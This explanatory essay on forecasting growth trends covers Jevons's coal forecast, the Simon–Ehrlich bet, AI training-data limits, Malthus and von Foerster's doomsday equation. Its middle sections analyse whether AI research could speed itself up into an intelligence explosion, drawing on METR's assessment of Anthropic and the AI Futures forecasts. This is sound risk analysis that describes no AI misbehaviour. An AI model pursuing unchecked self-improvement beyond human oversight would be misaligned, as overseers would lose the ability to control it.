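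Flux had suggested a reason for this in 1906. Coal use rose unusually fast while factories and railways were changing over to steam, and afterwards it only had to keep up with the growth of industry. Nobody could have seen this in seven years of data from the middle of the changeover.

Jevons had a good argument against relying on greater efficiency to slow the growth of coal use. When engines need less coal, steam power becomes cheaper, so people use more of it and may burn more coal in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Scottish ironmakers, for example, had cut the coal they needed per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total use of coal had risen tenfold.

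Jevons examined the possible substitutes for coal. Wind was too irregular, and a single large ironworks would have needed a thousand windmills. Water power was good but scarce in Britain. Replacing coal with wood would have taken forests two and a half times the size of the country. Petroleum was better than coal for many purposes, but it was expensive, and he thought its supply much more limited. He allowed that people might one day collect the energy of sunlight, but pointed out that Britain would then have no advantage, because other countries also get sunlight.

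Jevons was mostly right about the technology of his time and wrong about what would follow. Coal still supplied 72% of Britain's energy in 1961. In 2025 it supplied 0.8%, according to the British government's energy statistics (DUKES, *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases*, 2026). Gas, nuclear power and renewables have replaced coal in electricity generation, and the last coal-fired power station closed in September 2024. The country used 948,000 tonnes of coal in 2025, about 1% of what it mined in 1861. Most of the supply was imported, with Colombia the largest source, although Jevons had called importing coal a commercial impossibility.

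Britain almost stopped using coal long before it ran out. In 2024 a government agency estimated that companies could still economically mine about 3.8 billion tonnes, enough for some 4,000 years at the 2025 rate of use. Jevons correctly predicted that growth in coal use would slow within a century and that other countries would overtake Britain, as the United States did in coal output in 1899. But British incomes kept rising, and by 1961 they were nearly three times as high as when he wrote. The harm premise failed because British prosperity did not depend on having the cheapest coal.

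### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

If a resource is getting scarcer and people can't easily replace it, its price should rise. The economist Julian Simon used this reasoning to challenge Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who had predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968). Simon accepted that shortages raise prices for a while. But high prices lead people to use less, recycle, look for new deposits and invent substitutes, and he expected these responses to leave prices lower than before.

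In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals, chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made up a basket worth $1,000. If the basket cost more in 1990 after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it cost less, they would pay him. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. According to Gale Pooley and Marian Tupy, who tell the story on the website HumanProgress, the real price of the basket had fallen by 36%. (The payment was in 1990 dollars, and by then $1,000 from 1980 was worth about $1,600.)

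One decade is a small sample, and conditions in this one favored Simon. Metal prices were high when the bet began, and in 1985 the international cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them. The 1980s were among the 15 worst periods for Ehrlich. Pooley and Tupy repeated the exercise with data up to 2019 and found that Simon would have won most of the periods.

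| Rerun | Prices compared with | Ten-year periods | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 98 | 38.8% |
| HumanProgress | Hourly pay | 110 | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, without war years | Hourly pay | 73 | 69.9% |

Both reruns use metal prices from the US Geological Survey and differ mainly in what they compare those prices with. Between 1900 and 2019, the basket's price in dollars and American consumer prices both rose about thirtyfold, so the metals cost about the same relative to other goods at the end as at the start. But the hourly pay of blue-collar workers rose more than 230-fold, so the working time needed to buy the basket fell by 87%.

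The same thing happens on a smaller scale within each ten-year period. Pay rose faster than consumer prices by about 1.7% a year on average, or nearly 19% over ten years. If metals become 10% more expensive relative to other goods in that time, Ehrlich wins by that measure, but Simon wins if prices are compared with pay, because metals have become 7% cheaper relative to pay.

The original bet adjusted for inflation, so Kiel and colleagues are closer to its terms. Nordhaus, however, argues that comparing prices with wages is more informative about limits to growth. In his model, if resources and labour keep constant shares of income, resources become more expensive relative to labour whenever the workforce grows faster than resource use. Yet the prices of oil and coal relative to American wages fell by a factor of five to six and a half between 1880 and 1970, and those of copper, iron ore,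 lead and zinc fell by about 2% a year over a century. He takes this as evidence that technology was saving resources faster than they were becoming scarce. Most of these declines stopped around 1970, and the price of standing timber rose throughout.

Comparing metal prices with wages shows whether scarcity is making people poorer, and so far it clearly hasn't. It doesn't show that metals have become more plentiful relative to other goods, because an hour's pay now buys more of almost any factory good than it did in 1900. It would buy more metal too, even if mining had improved more slowly than other industries.

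The jump from 54% to 70% is harder to defend. The original contract cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when it ended, so Pooley and Tupy dropped the 37 periods that ended in war years. Simon would have won only about nine of those. Leaving them out makes some sense, because wars raise metal prices for reasons unrelated to depletion. But the remaining sample still includes periods that began during a war, which favour Simon because prices were already high. It also includes periods that ended in recessions, which lower prices just as artificially.

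All three percentages also rest on less data than they appear to. Ten-year periods that start one year apart share nine years, and 108 years contain only ten separate decades. An earlier study that Kiel and colleagues cite looked at those ten and found that Simon would have won five. With so little independent evidence, results of 39% and 54% are hard to distinguish from those of coin tosses.

The choice of end date and metals also matters. The data in *Luck or Skill?* end in 2007, during a metal price boom caused largely by China's rapid industrialisation. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, follows inflation-adjusted prices to 2024, when copper and chromium cost more than in 1980 but an index of 42 commodities was lower. The same index shows a modest upward trend since 1950.

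Prices in the reruns never came near the level that a catastrophe would require. Even by the measure that favours Ehrlich, the basket gained 10.5% on average over ten years, or 1% a year. If owners of copper mines expected a severe shortage in twenty years, many would hold back copper to sell then, which would raise the price now. Stable prices therefore mean people with money at stake do not expect such a shortage. They could be mistaken, and prices also react to recessions, cartels and speculation.

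Prices don't limit the use of resources that nobody owns. Nobody pays to use the atmosphere unless a government makes them, so carbon dioxide can build up in it even while metal prices fall. Ehrlich's concern about such resources was reasonable. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a new bet on different indicators, which Simon refused. Kirchner reports that a recent evaluation of those indicators found mixed results.

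### Running out of text to train AI

In AI, text was the input that seemed about to run out. Developers train language models to predict the next word in human writing, and larger models need more examples. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues estimated how much text existed and when developers would have used all of it.

The largest training sets in 2022 held about 2 trillion words, and their size was doubling every 16 months. The stock of high-quality text, such as books, news, scientific papers and the better parts of the web, was about 9 trillion words and was growing by only 4% to 5% a year. Getting from 2 trillion to 9 trillion takes 2.2 doublings, or just under three years, so this text would run out before 2026. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

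In a 2024 revision, Villalobos and colleagues put the date between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. They now counted carefully filtered ordinary web pages and allowed for training on the same text several times. This raised the usable stock to about 400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 300 trillion words. Because use was growing exponentially, having about thirty times as much text delayed the date by only a few years.

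Developers have used more than the original 9 trillion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, about 11 trillion words, in 2024. A year later the Chinese company Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3, some of which other AI models had written. The first forecast was right about how fast training sets would grow, but 9 trillion words was not a limit. It is too early to judge the second forecast.

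Text also differs from coal in that using it doesn't destroy it. Once developers have trained a model on all available text, they can train every later model on it too, but they can't keep doubling the amount. The input stops growing but doesn't shrink, so Nordhaus's μ is zero.

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find a way around the limit and compared several options. Paying people to write more would be too expensive. Ten million people typing all day for a year would produce 70 trillion words and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Using private messages and social media posts might delay the shortage by a year and a half, but it would seriously violate people's privacy. Text written by AI models, called synthetic data, looked more promising. OpenAI's models reportedly already produced 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

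The main difficulty with synthetic data has been its quality rather than its quantity. A model that trains repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose the rarer features of human writing and become repetitive. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. Microsoft's phi-4, a small model from December 2024, got about 40% of its training mixture from synthetic text. It outscored GPT-4o, the much larger model that had helped to produce that text, on graduate-level science and competition mathematics. It did far worse at recalling facts, partly because small models store fewer of them. Synthetic text can explain and rearrange information already in the model that generated it, but it is a poor source of new facts.

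Reinforcement learning needs no human examples when a computer can check the answer. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described an experiment in which a model attempted mathematical and programming problems and received a reward for each correct answer. The model saw no human solutions during this stage, yet its score on a difficult American mathematics exam rose from 16% to 71%.

Developers also found that models do better if they use more computation on each answer. OpenAI's o1 solved 74% of the problems on the same exam with one attempt at each, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. The extra computation improves answers without new training text, and developers can use the best answers to train the next model.

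These methods have worked well so far on tasks with checkable answers. The best time horizon more than tripled between November 2025 and April 2026, when, according to the first forecast, high-quality text should already have run out. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was also in a field where a computer can check each step. Laboratories publish little about how they train their best models, so outsiders can't tell how much each substitute has contributed.

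The evidence that synthetic data helps is weaker for work that no program can grade, such as advice or literary writing. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues doubted that its success in mathematics and programming would carry over. Developers can ask another model to grade the answers, but that model's mistakes then become part of the training.

Human text may still be an essential input. DeepSeek's experiment began with a model that had already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, most of them from human writing. But a fixed supply of text limits progress only if more capable models need more of it, and developers have been learning to get more from the same text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because models use data more efficiently. If that continues, the same text will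 support better models every year.

Synthetic data, reinforcement learning and longer answers all replace text with computation. A developer who runs short of text therefore needs more chips and electricity, which Epoch AI considered tighter limits than data for the rest of this decade.

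## Whether AI research speeds itself up

A developer who cannot get more chips can still write software that does more with the ones they have. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Better chips and larger budgets together multiply the available computing by almost four a year. Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind better algorithms. As AI systems take over this work, each improvement in AI also makes these systems better at producing the next one.

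If this feedback is strong enough, each doubling takes less time than the one before. Growth is then hyperbolic, and someone who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart will expect the danger too late. Genewein and colleagues point out that limits usually turn such growth into an S-curve long before it approaches infinity. But nobody knows where those limits are for AI research.

### The research equation

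Better AI can do more research, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more work. Economists usually combine the two effects in one equation:

growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of the software, measured by how much a given amount of computing achieves, and R is the amount of research. The exponent λ determines how much progress speeds up when research increases. It is often below one because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β determines how much harder progress gets as the software improves. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses λ = 0.4 and β = 0.32 by default. With those values, doubling R makes progress 32% faster, and each doubling of A makes it 20% slower.

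If a fixed number of people do the research, R is constant and growth slows with every doubling. Now suppose that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Each doubling now takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get shorter if the ratio λ/β is above one and longer if it is below one. If it is exactly one, they stay the same length and growth is exponential. The table shows three successive doublings, the first taking a year.

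| λ | β | Ratio λ/β | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 12 | 10.4 | 9.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 12 | 11.4 | 10.7 |

The ratio determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates also depends on the exponents themselves. The ratio is 1.25 in both of the last two rows, yet the formula reaches infinity after less than eight years in the first of them and after more than 18 in the second, which would leave far more time for something else to intervene.

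AI can also shorten doubling times considerably when the ratio is below one. With the exponents in the first row and a fixed number of human researchers, the second doubling would take 48 months and the third 192. Replacing the researchers with AI cuts these times to 24 and 48 months, though growth still slows.

### Estimates of the ratio

When software improves at a steady percentage rate, the two effects must cancel. This means λ times the growth rate of research equals β times the growth rate of software, so λ/β is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research.

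Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) made calculations of this kind for several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. The density of computer chips grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it grew by about 7% a year, or 18-fold in total, which gives a ratio of about five. For the productivity of the whole American economy, the ratio was only about a third. Ideas were getting harder to find in both cases, but for chips the extra difficulty was small compared with the progress.

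The relevant ratio here is for AI software, and the data on it are poor. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied five kinds of software. They estimated a ratio of 0.825 for computer chess, where they had the best data. The table gives their 90% intervals for the other four.

| Software | 90% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning from fewer attempts) | 0.46–3.67 |
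| SAT solvers (logic puzzles) | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming (optimisation) | 0.25–3.10 |

Only the interval for SAT solvers is entirely above one. Erdil and colleagues also warn that dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates the ratio for chess by a good deal, because this method attributes all progress to the measured research, whatever caused it. Rapid progress can also attract more researchers to a field, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this in the chess data.

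Other estimates are mostly a little above one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded that the ratio for AI was probably high enough for progress to accelerate. Davidson's later simulations with Tom Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites newer work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research, based on limited data, range from 1.2 to 1.9. *GATE* uses 1.25, but allows for an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in β. If that range is centred on the default, the ratio could be from 0.4 to 4.

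These studies share authors, methods and some data, so their agreement on a ratio slightly above one is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. They also cover only the past, and the ratio can fall as a field matures. Growth accelerates only while the ratio stays above one.

### Computing power as a second input

AI research requires computing power as well as ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes several uses of computing, any of which could hold up progress: running the AI systems that do the research, testing the resulting ideas in experiments, and training the next model. Better software makes the AI systems more productive researchers, but it doesn't supply more chips for their experiments.

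How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research work and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other. In the third row of the first table, the ratio is 2 and growth accelerates quickly. Suppose that research in that case needs both AI labour, which grows with A, and a fixed supply of computing for experiments, with equal weight on each.

| Elasticity of substitution | First doubling | Second | Third |
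|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments need no computing | 12 months | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 11.3 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 12 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 13.5 | 16.5 |

With an elasticity of 2, the acceleration is slower but still happens. At 1, it disappears, even though the ratio is well above the usual estimates. At 0.5, computing is an essential input, and growth slows from the start. Growth would not stop altogether. In practice developers keep buying chips, so progress would continue at a pace set largely by how fast they can add more.

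Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, computing and research work were substitutes, which would allow an explosion. When they used a second model that accounted for the size of the leading AI systems at the time, the two were complements, which would probably prevent an explosion. The second model reflects a real difficulty, because a company with ten times as many chips can run no more full-size experiments than before if its best model also takes ten times as much computing to train.

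So the answer depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an idea that works in a small model nearly always works in a large one, researchers can test many ideas with a fixed supply of chips, and more efficient software lets them test even more. They can test far fewer if the value of many ideas only becomes clear at full size. Data on four companies over ten years are unlikely to settle this, particularly since AI did little of the research in those years.

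People can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that complement each other. Better software lets each chip do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect is essential when the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. If AI does 90% of the work instantly but people must do the other 10% at their usual speed, research goes at most ten times as fast, even with a million more copies of the AI. The model leaves out shortages of computing for experiments and training, so it addresses only the question of when AI can replace human researchers.

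Nordhaus, who had criticised World3 with his own growth model, later asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) whether the whole economy was heading for this kind of acceleration. The key question is again how easily one input can replace another. If information technology can easily replace other inputs, it will gradually take over production, and growth will speed up without limit. Nordhaus identified signs that should appear in economic statistics beforehand, including rising productivity growth, an accelerating fall in the prices of capital goods, and a growing share of income going to the owners of capital.

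He checked seven such signs, mostly in American data, and five of them pointed away from a singularity. The other two pointed toward one, but were changing so slowly that it would be at least a century away. This is good evidence that no general acceleration was under way when he wrote, but much weaker evidence about AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy. The feedback could run for some time inside a few companies before it showed up in national statistics, so evidence from inside those companies would be more useful.

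### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work at the company in the autumn of 2026 by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not surprise them.

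The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

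Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone would fit a single jump when Mythos launched and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from AI, and stressed how uncertain this was. Its staff were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. They reported that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though some researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

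Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could help other developers to move faster. The missing parts include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.)

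The redactions therefore affect the feedback claim more than the basic finding. The published scores support an acceleration of some size, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on whether AI caused it and whether anything will soon stop it. They have reasonable grounds to do so, since METR took no payment, disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and criticised the redactions even though it might lose access later as a result. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year. That conclusion should count as an informed opinion, since most of the analysis behind it is secret.

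### How much of the speed-up came from AI

A doubling in the overall rate of AI progress implies a much larger change in research work. AI capability grows through both better software and more training compute. Cotra calculates that if each normally supplies half the growth and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, software's share is slightly under half, so a factor of three is about right.

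Software progress needs both research work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing stays on its previous trend, tripling the pace requires 3² = 9 times as much work. Because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, the amount of work has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. Cotra's rough figure is ten times, close to the twelve times that Anthropic's staff informally reported.

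That is hard to reconcile with how much work AI does on its own. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the company's model Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, Claude would also have to speed up the work people still lead by more than seven times. Programmers may be getting that much help with code, but it seems like a lot to expect for deciding which experiments to run.

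METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found a solid but smaller effect in a direct experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-fold gain is relative to an older AI model, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger. However, the study was a pilot with a single, clearly defined task, so it did not test how well AI helps researchers choose what to work on, which is often the hard part of research.

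Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR credits AI with too much. If AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to give them more computing for experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

(research work)^0.55 · (research computing)^0.45

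If both inputs grow by the same factor, the extra work accounts for 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Fifty-five per cent of METR's 80% is 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that the share due to AI is below half. METR is confident in its finding about training compute, but that finding doesn't rule out a share below half, because experiments are a separate use of chips. However, Tadepalli's argument starts from Anthropic's incentives, and the published figures don't show how much computing Anthropic moved to research.

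The answer also affects the dispute over bottlenecks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the assessment refutes the strongest bottleneck views, which imply that extra research work achieves little unless computing grows faster too. This argument relies on Davidson's belief that only the work had sped up. If Tadepalli is right that research computing also grew faster, the assessment is much weaker evidence of what would happen with a fixed supply of computing. Davidson already considers a later bottleneck quite plausible and calls the case for an intelligence explosion far from overwhelming.

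*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous blogger, raises a more basic objection. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their progress also roughly doubled. Nobody attributes OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, since the AI of 2024 was not good enough. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning a year later and gained the same one-time benefit. If AI assistance had added a second doubling to the first, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they are not.

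This explanation fits the public data well, including the drop from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. It also fits METR's view that other factors helped in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR's staff, who saw the internal evidence, thought AI was responsible for most of the *current* speed-up. If this was a one-time gain, progress should settle at a faster but steady pace, as OpenAI's did. If AI research is speeding itself up, the pace at Anthropic should keep rising through 2027 without a matching rise in computing.

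### The November forecasts

Few forecasters had expected an acceleration this large. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Lifland and colleagues, who run the AI Futures Project, calculated that METR's figures implied a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. Less than three months earlier, such a speed-up had less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

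They revised their forecasts on 10 November. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Several simple extrapolations gave similar dates. One assumed that progress would continue at its recent rate without accelerating further, and it still predicted a superhuman researcher by the end of 2027. Another extended the productivity gains that Anthropic's staff reported and gave mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues also kept only the simulated futures from their existing model in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. The median date in those was February 2027, but it moved later when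 they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May.

The filtered result is the least convincing of these. If a model gave an event less than a 4% chance and the event then happened, the model may well be wrong, and the few simulations that match the event use extreme settings. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. The extrapolations depend less on the model, but they are not independent of each other, because most rely on the same year of data from one company. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, extending the recent rise in AI's productivity will give dates that are too early.

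The AI Futures model is also extremely sensitive to a constant that sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last. If the constant is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of AI progress, while at 0.92 each takes 8% less than the one before. With settings that put superintelligence in 2034, raising the constant from 0.92 to 1 moves the forecast to after 2045.

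Lowering this constant from 1 to 0.92 changes the horizon's growth from exponential to hyperbolic. At 1, twenty doublings take twenty times as much progress as the first. At 0.92, they take about ten times as much, and even infinitely many would take only 12.5 times as much. Over the first three doublings, the two versions differ by only 8%, well within the measurement error. An error of less than a tenth in this one constant can therefore change the kind of growth, whereas random errors in World3's constants rarely changed the shape of its curves.

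This is a strong reason not to rely on any particular year from the model, whether 2034 or 2046. It doesn't show that superintelligence is far away, because a sceptic has no better evidence for setting the constant at 1 than the AI Futures Project had for 0.92, and a value of 0.9 would bring the date forward. It also has little bearing on METR's finding that progress has sped up, which comes from benchmark scores and internal records. Short forecasts that extend the current pace are little affected too, because the constant matters most over many doublings.

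Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped estimate the ratio for chess, doubts that the feedback is strong enough. He discussed the question with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project on 27 November in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that within three years AI would improve itself by many orders of magnitude on a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, while Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

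The gap between them could come from fairly small disagreements. A software explosion by 2029 requires that AI takes over nearly all AI research by then, that the ratio is above one, and that computing for experiments doesn't hold it back. Giving these steps chances of 60%, 50% and 60% results in 18%, while giving each of them 80% results in 51%. The available evidence fits Erdil's number somewhat better, because the published intervals for the ratio are wide and Whitfill and Wu's two models differ even on whether computing is a substitute. One in five is still very high for an event of this size, and Patel reports that the two agreed either probability called for a serious plan.

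The warning about AI doesn't depend entirely on an explosion. Davidson expects that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if it never accelerated further. A strong feedback loop would also leave less and less time to respond. In the example with a ratio of 2 and no need for extra computing, the first doubling takes a year and the sixth takes two months.

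## Trends broken by a change in the underlying process

Growth that speeds itself up can end without reaching a ceiling. World population grew faster and faster for centuries, but from about 1970 its growth slowed because people had started to have fewer children, even though food per person was still rising. A change like this in the process that generates a trend is called a regime change, and the old growth rate no longer applies after it.

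On an S-curve, the same process continues but weakens as the quantity nears its ceiling, so someone who knows the ceiling can predict the slowdown. A regime change can happen at any level and can speed up or slow down growth. To predict one, a forecaster has to know what drives the trend and notice when it starts to change.

Whether something counts as a regime change depends partly on how much a model includes. The arrival of jets is a regime change relative to a curve fitted to propeller aircraft, but it is the next step in the same process in a model that covers a succession of engines.

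### Malthus and the pre-industrial economy

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years, as it had in the United States, while food production can at best rise by a fixed amount in each 25-year period. He started with seven million people in Britain and just enough food for them. After a century of unchecked growth, there would be 112 million people but food for only 35 million. He didn't expect the population ever to get that large, because he thought hunger, disease and late marriage already kept it in line with the food supply and always would.

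Economists now express this with two relationships. With a fixed amount of land, income per head y depends on technology A and population N:

y = A / N^α

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how much crowding lowers income. The population grows when income is above some level y* at which births equal deaths, and it shrinks when income is below that level. It therefore settles at

N = (A / y*)^(1/α)

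In the long run, better technology increases the population but not income per person. Suppose α is one half and someone invents a plough that doubles A. Income doubles at first. Families then have more children and fewer of them die, until the population is four times as large and income is back at y*.

Malthus's account describes much of history before 1800 quite well. The Black Death roughly halved England's population of nearly five million. By the mid-1400s real wages had roughly doubled, but workers lost most of the gain when the population recovered in the 1500s. In *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (2011), Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor compared countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Places with better land or a longer history of farming had much denser populations but were not noticeably richer.

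The Malthusian model does not fit England perfectly. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate in *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (2015) that English income per head about doubled between the late 13th century and 1700. That growth, less than 0.2% a year, was too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime, but a strictly Malthusian economy should have had none.

Both relationships changed soon after Malthus wrote. Technology improved faster than population growth could absorb the gains, and land mattered less because coal replaced wood and ships brought grain from other continents. Great Britain's population grew from 10.5 million in 1801 to 37 million in 1901, slightly more than Malthus's 35 million, while income per head more than doubled. Then higher incomes stopped leading to larger families. In England the number of children per woman fell from about five in the 1870s to about two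 in the 1930s. Economists call the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones the demographic transition.

Someone in 1798 with six centuries of English wage data would have found good support for Malthus. The steam engines and cotton mills of a few counties were evidence that Malthus was about to be wrong, but they were still too small a part of the economy to affect national wages much.

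### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They argued that population growth works differently in people than in most animals. Animals compete for food, so each does worse as their numbers rise. People communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can be better at keeping its members alive. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population:

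growth rate of N = a · N^(1/k)

When k is 1, the growth rate is proportional to the population and growth is exactly hyperbolic. Von Foerster and colleagues fitted the formula to about two dozen estimates of world population over two thousand years and found a k of 0.99. The result was

N(t) = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

which reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. The margin of error was about five and a half years either way, so nobody could take the exact day seriously. (It was also von Foerster's birthday.) The paper had a serious target, though. Optimists were saying that technology would always feed a growing population, and von Foerster and colleagues replied that in this case people would not starve but would be squeezed to death.

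The table compares the formula's values on 1 January with United Nations estimates. Growth is the yearly average since the previous row, or since 1950 for the first row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
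| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 8.9% | 1.2% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 34% | 0.8% |

For the first decade or so, the forecast looked too cautious because the population was growing faster than the formula predicted. The mathematician James Serrin pointed this out in *Science* in 1975. But women had already begun to have fewer children. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the mid-1960s to a little over two today. It fell in both rich and poor countries, without any general shortage of food or space.

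Population growth fell below the formula's rate around 1980, but the population was already above the formula's level, so the two levels did not cross until about 1995, when both were 5.8 billion. Two decades after the process behind it had broken down, the forecast was as accurate as it had ever been. Comparing growth rates is therefore a better way to catch a regime change early than comparing levels.

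The formula also fits the distant past less closely than it appears to. It gives 95 million people for the year 1, while modern estimates range from about 170 million to 300 million.

### Why population growth had accelerated

Michael Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, gave an economic reason for the hyperbola. Suppose that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the population:

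growth rate of A = c · N

In Malthus's economy, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises the population by 1/α per cent. Because more people also produce more ideas, which improve technology, the population's percentage growth rate is (c/α) · N, proportional to its size. Von Foerster's numbers imply growth of about 0.5% a year at one billion people and 1.6% at three billion.

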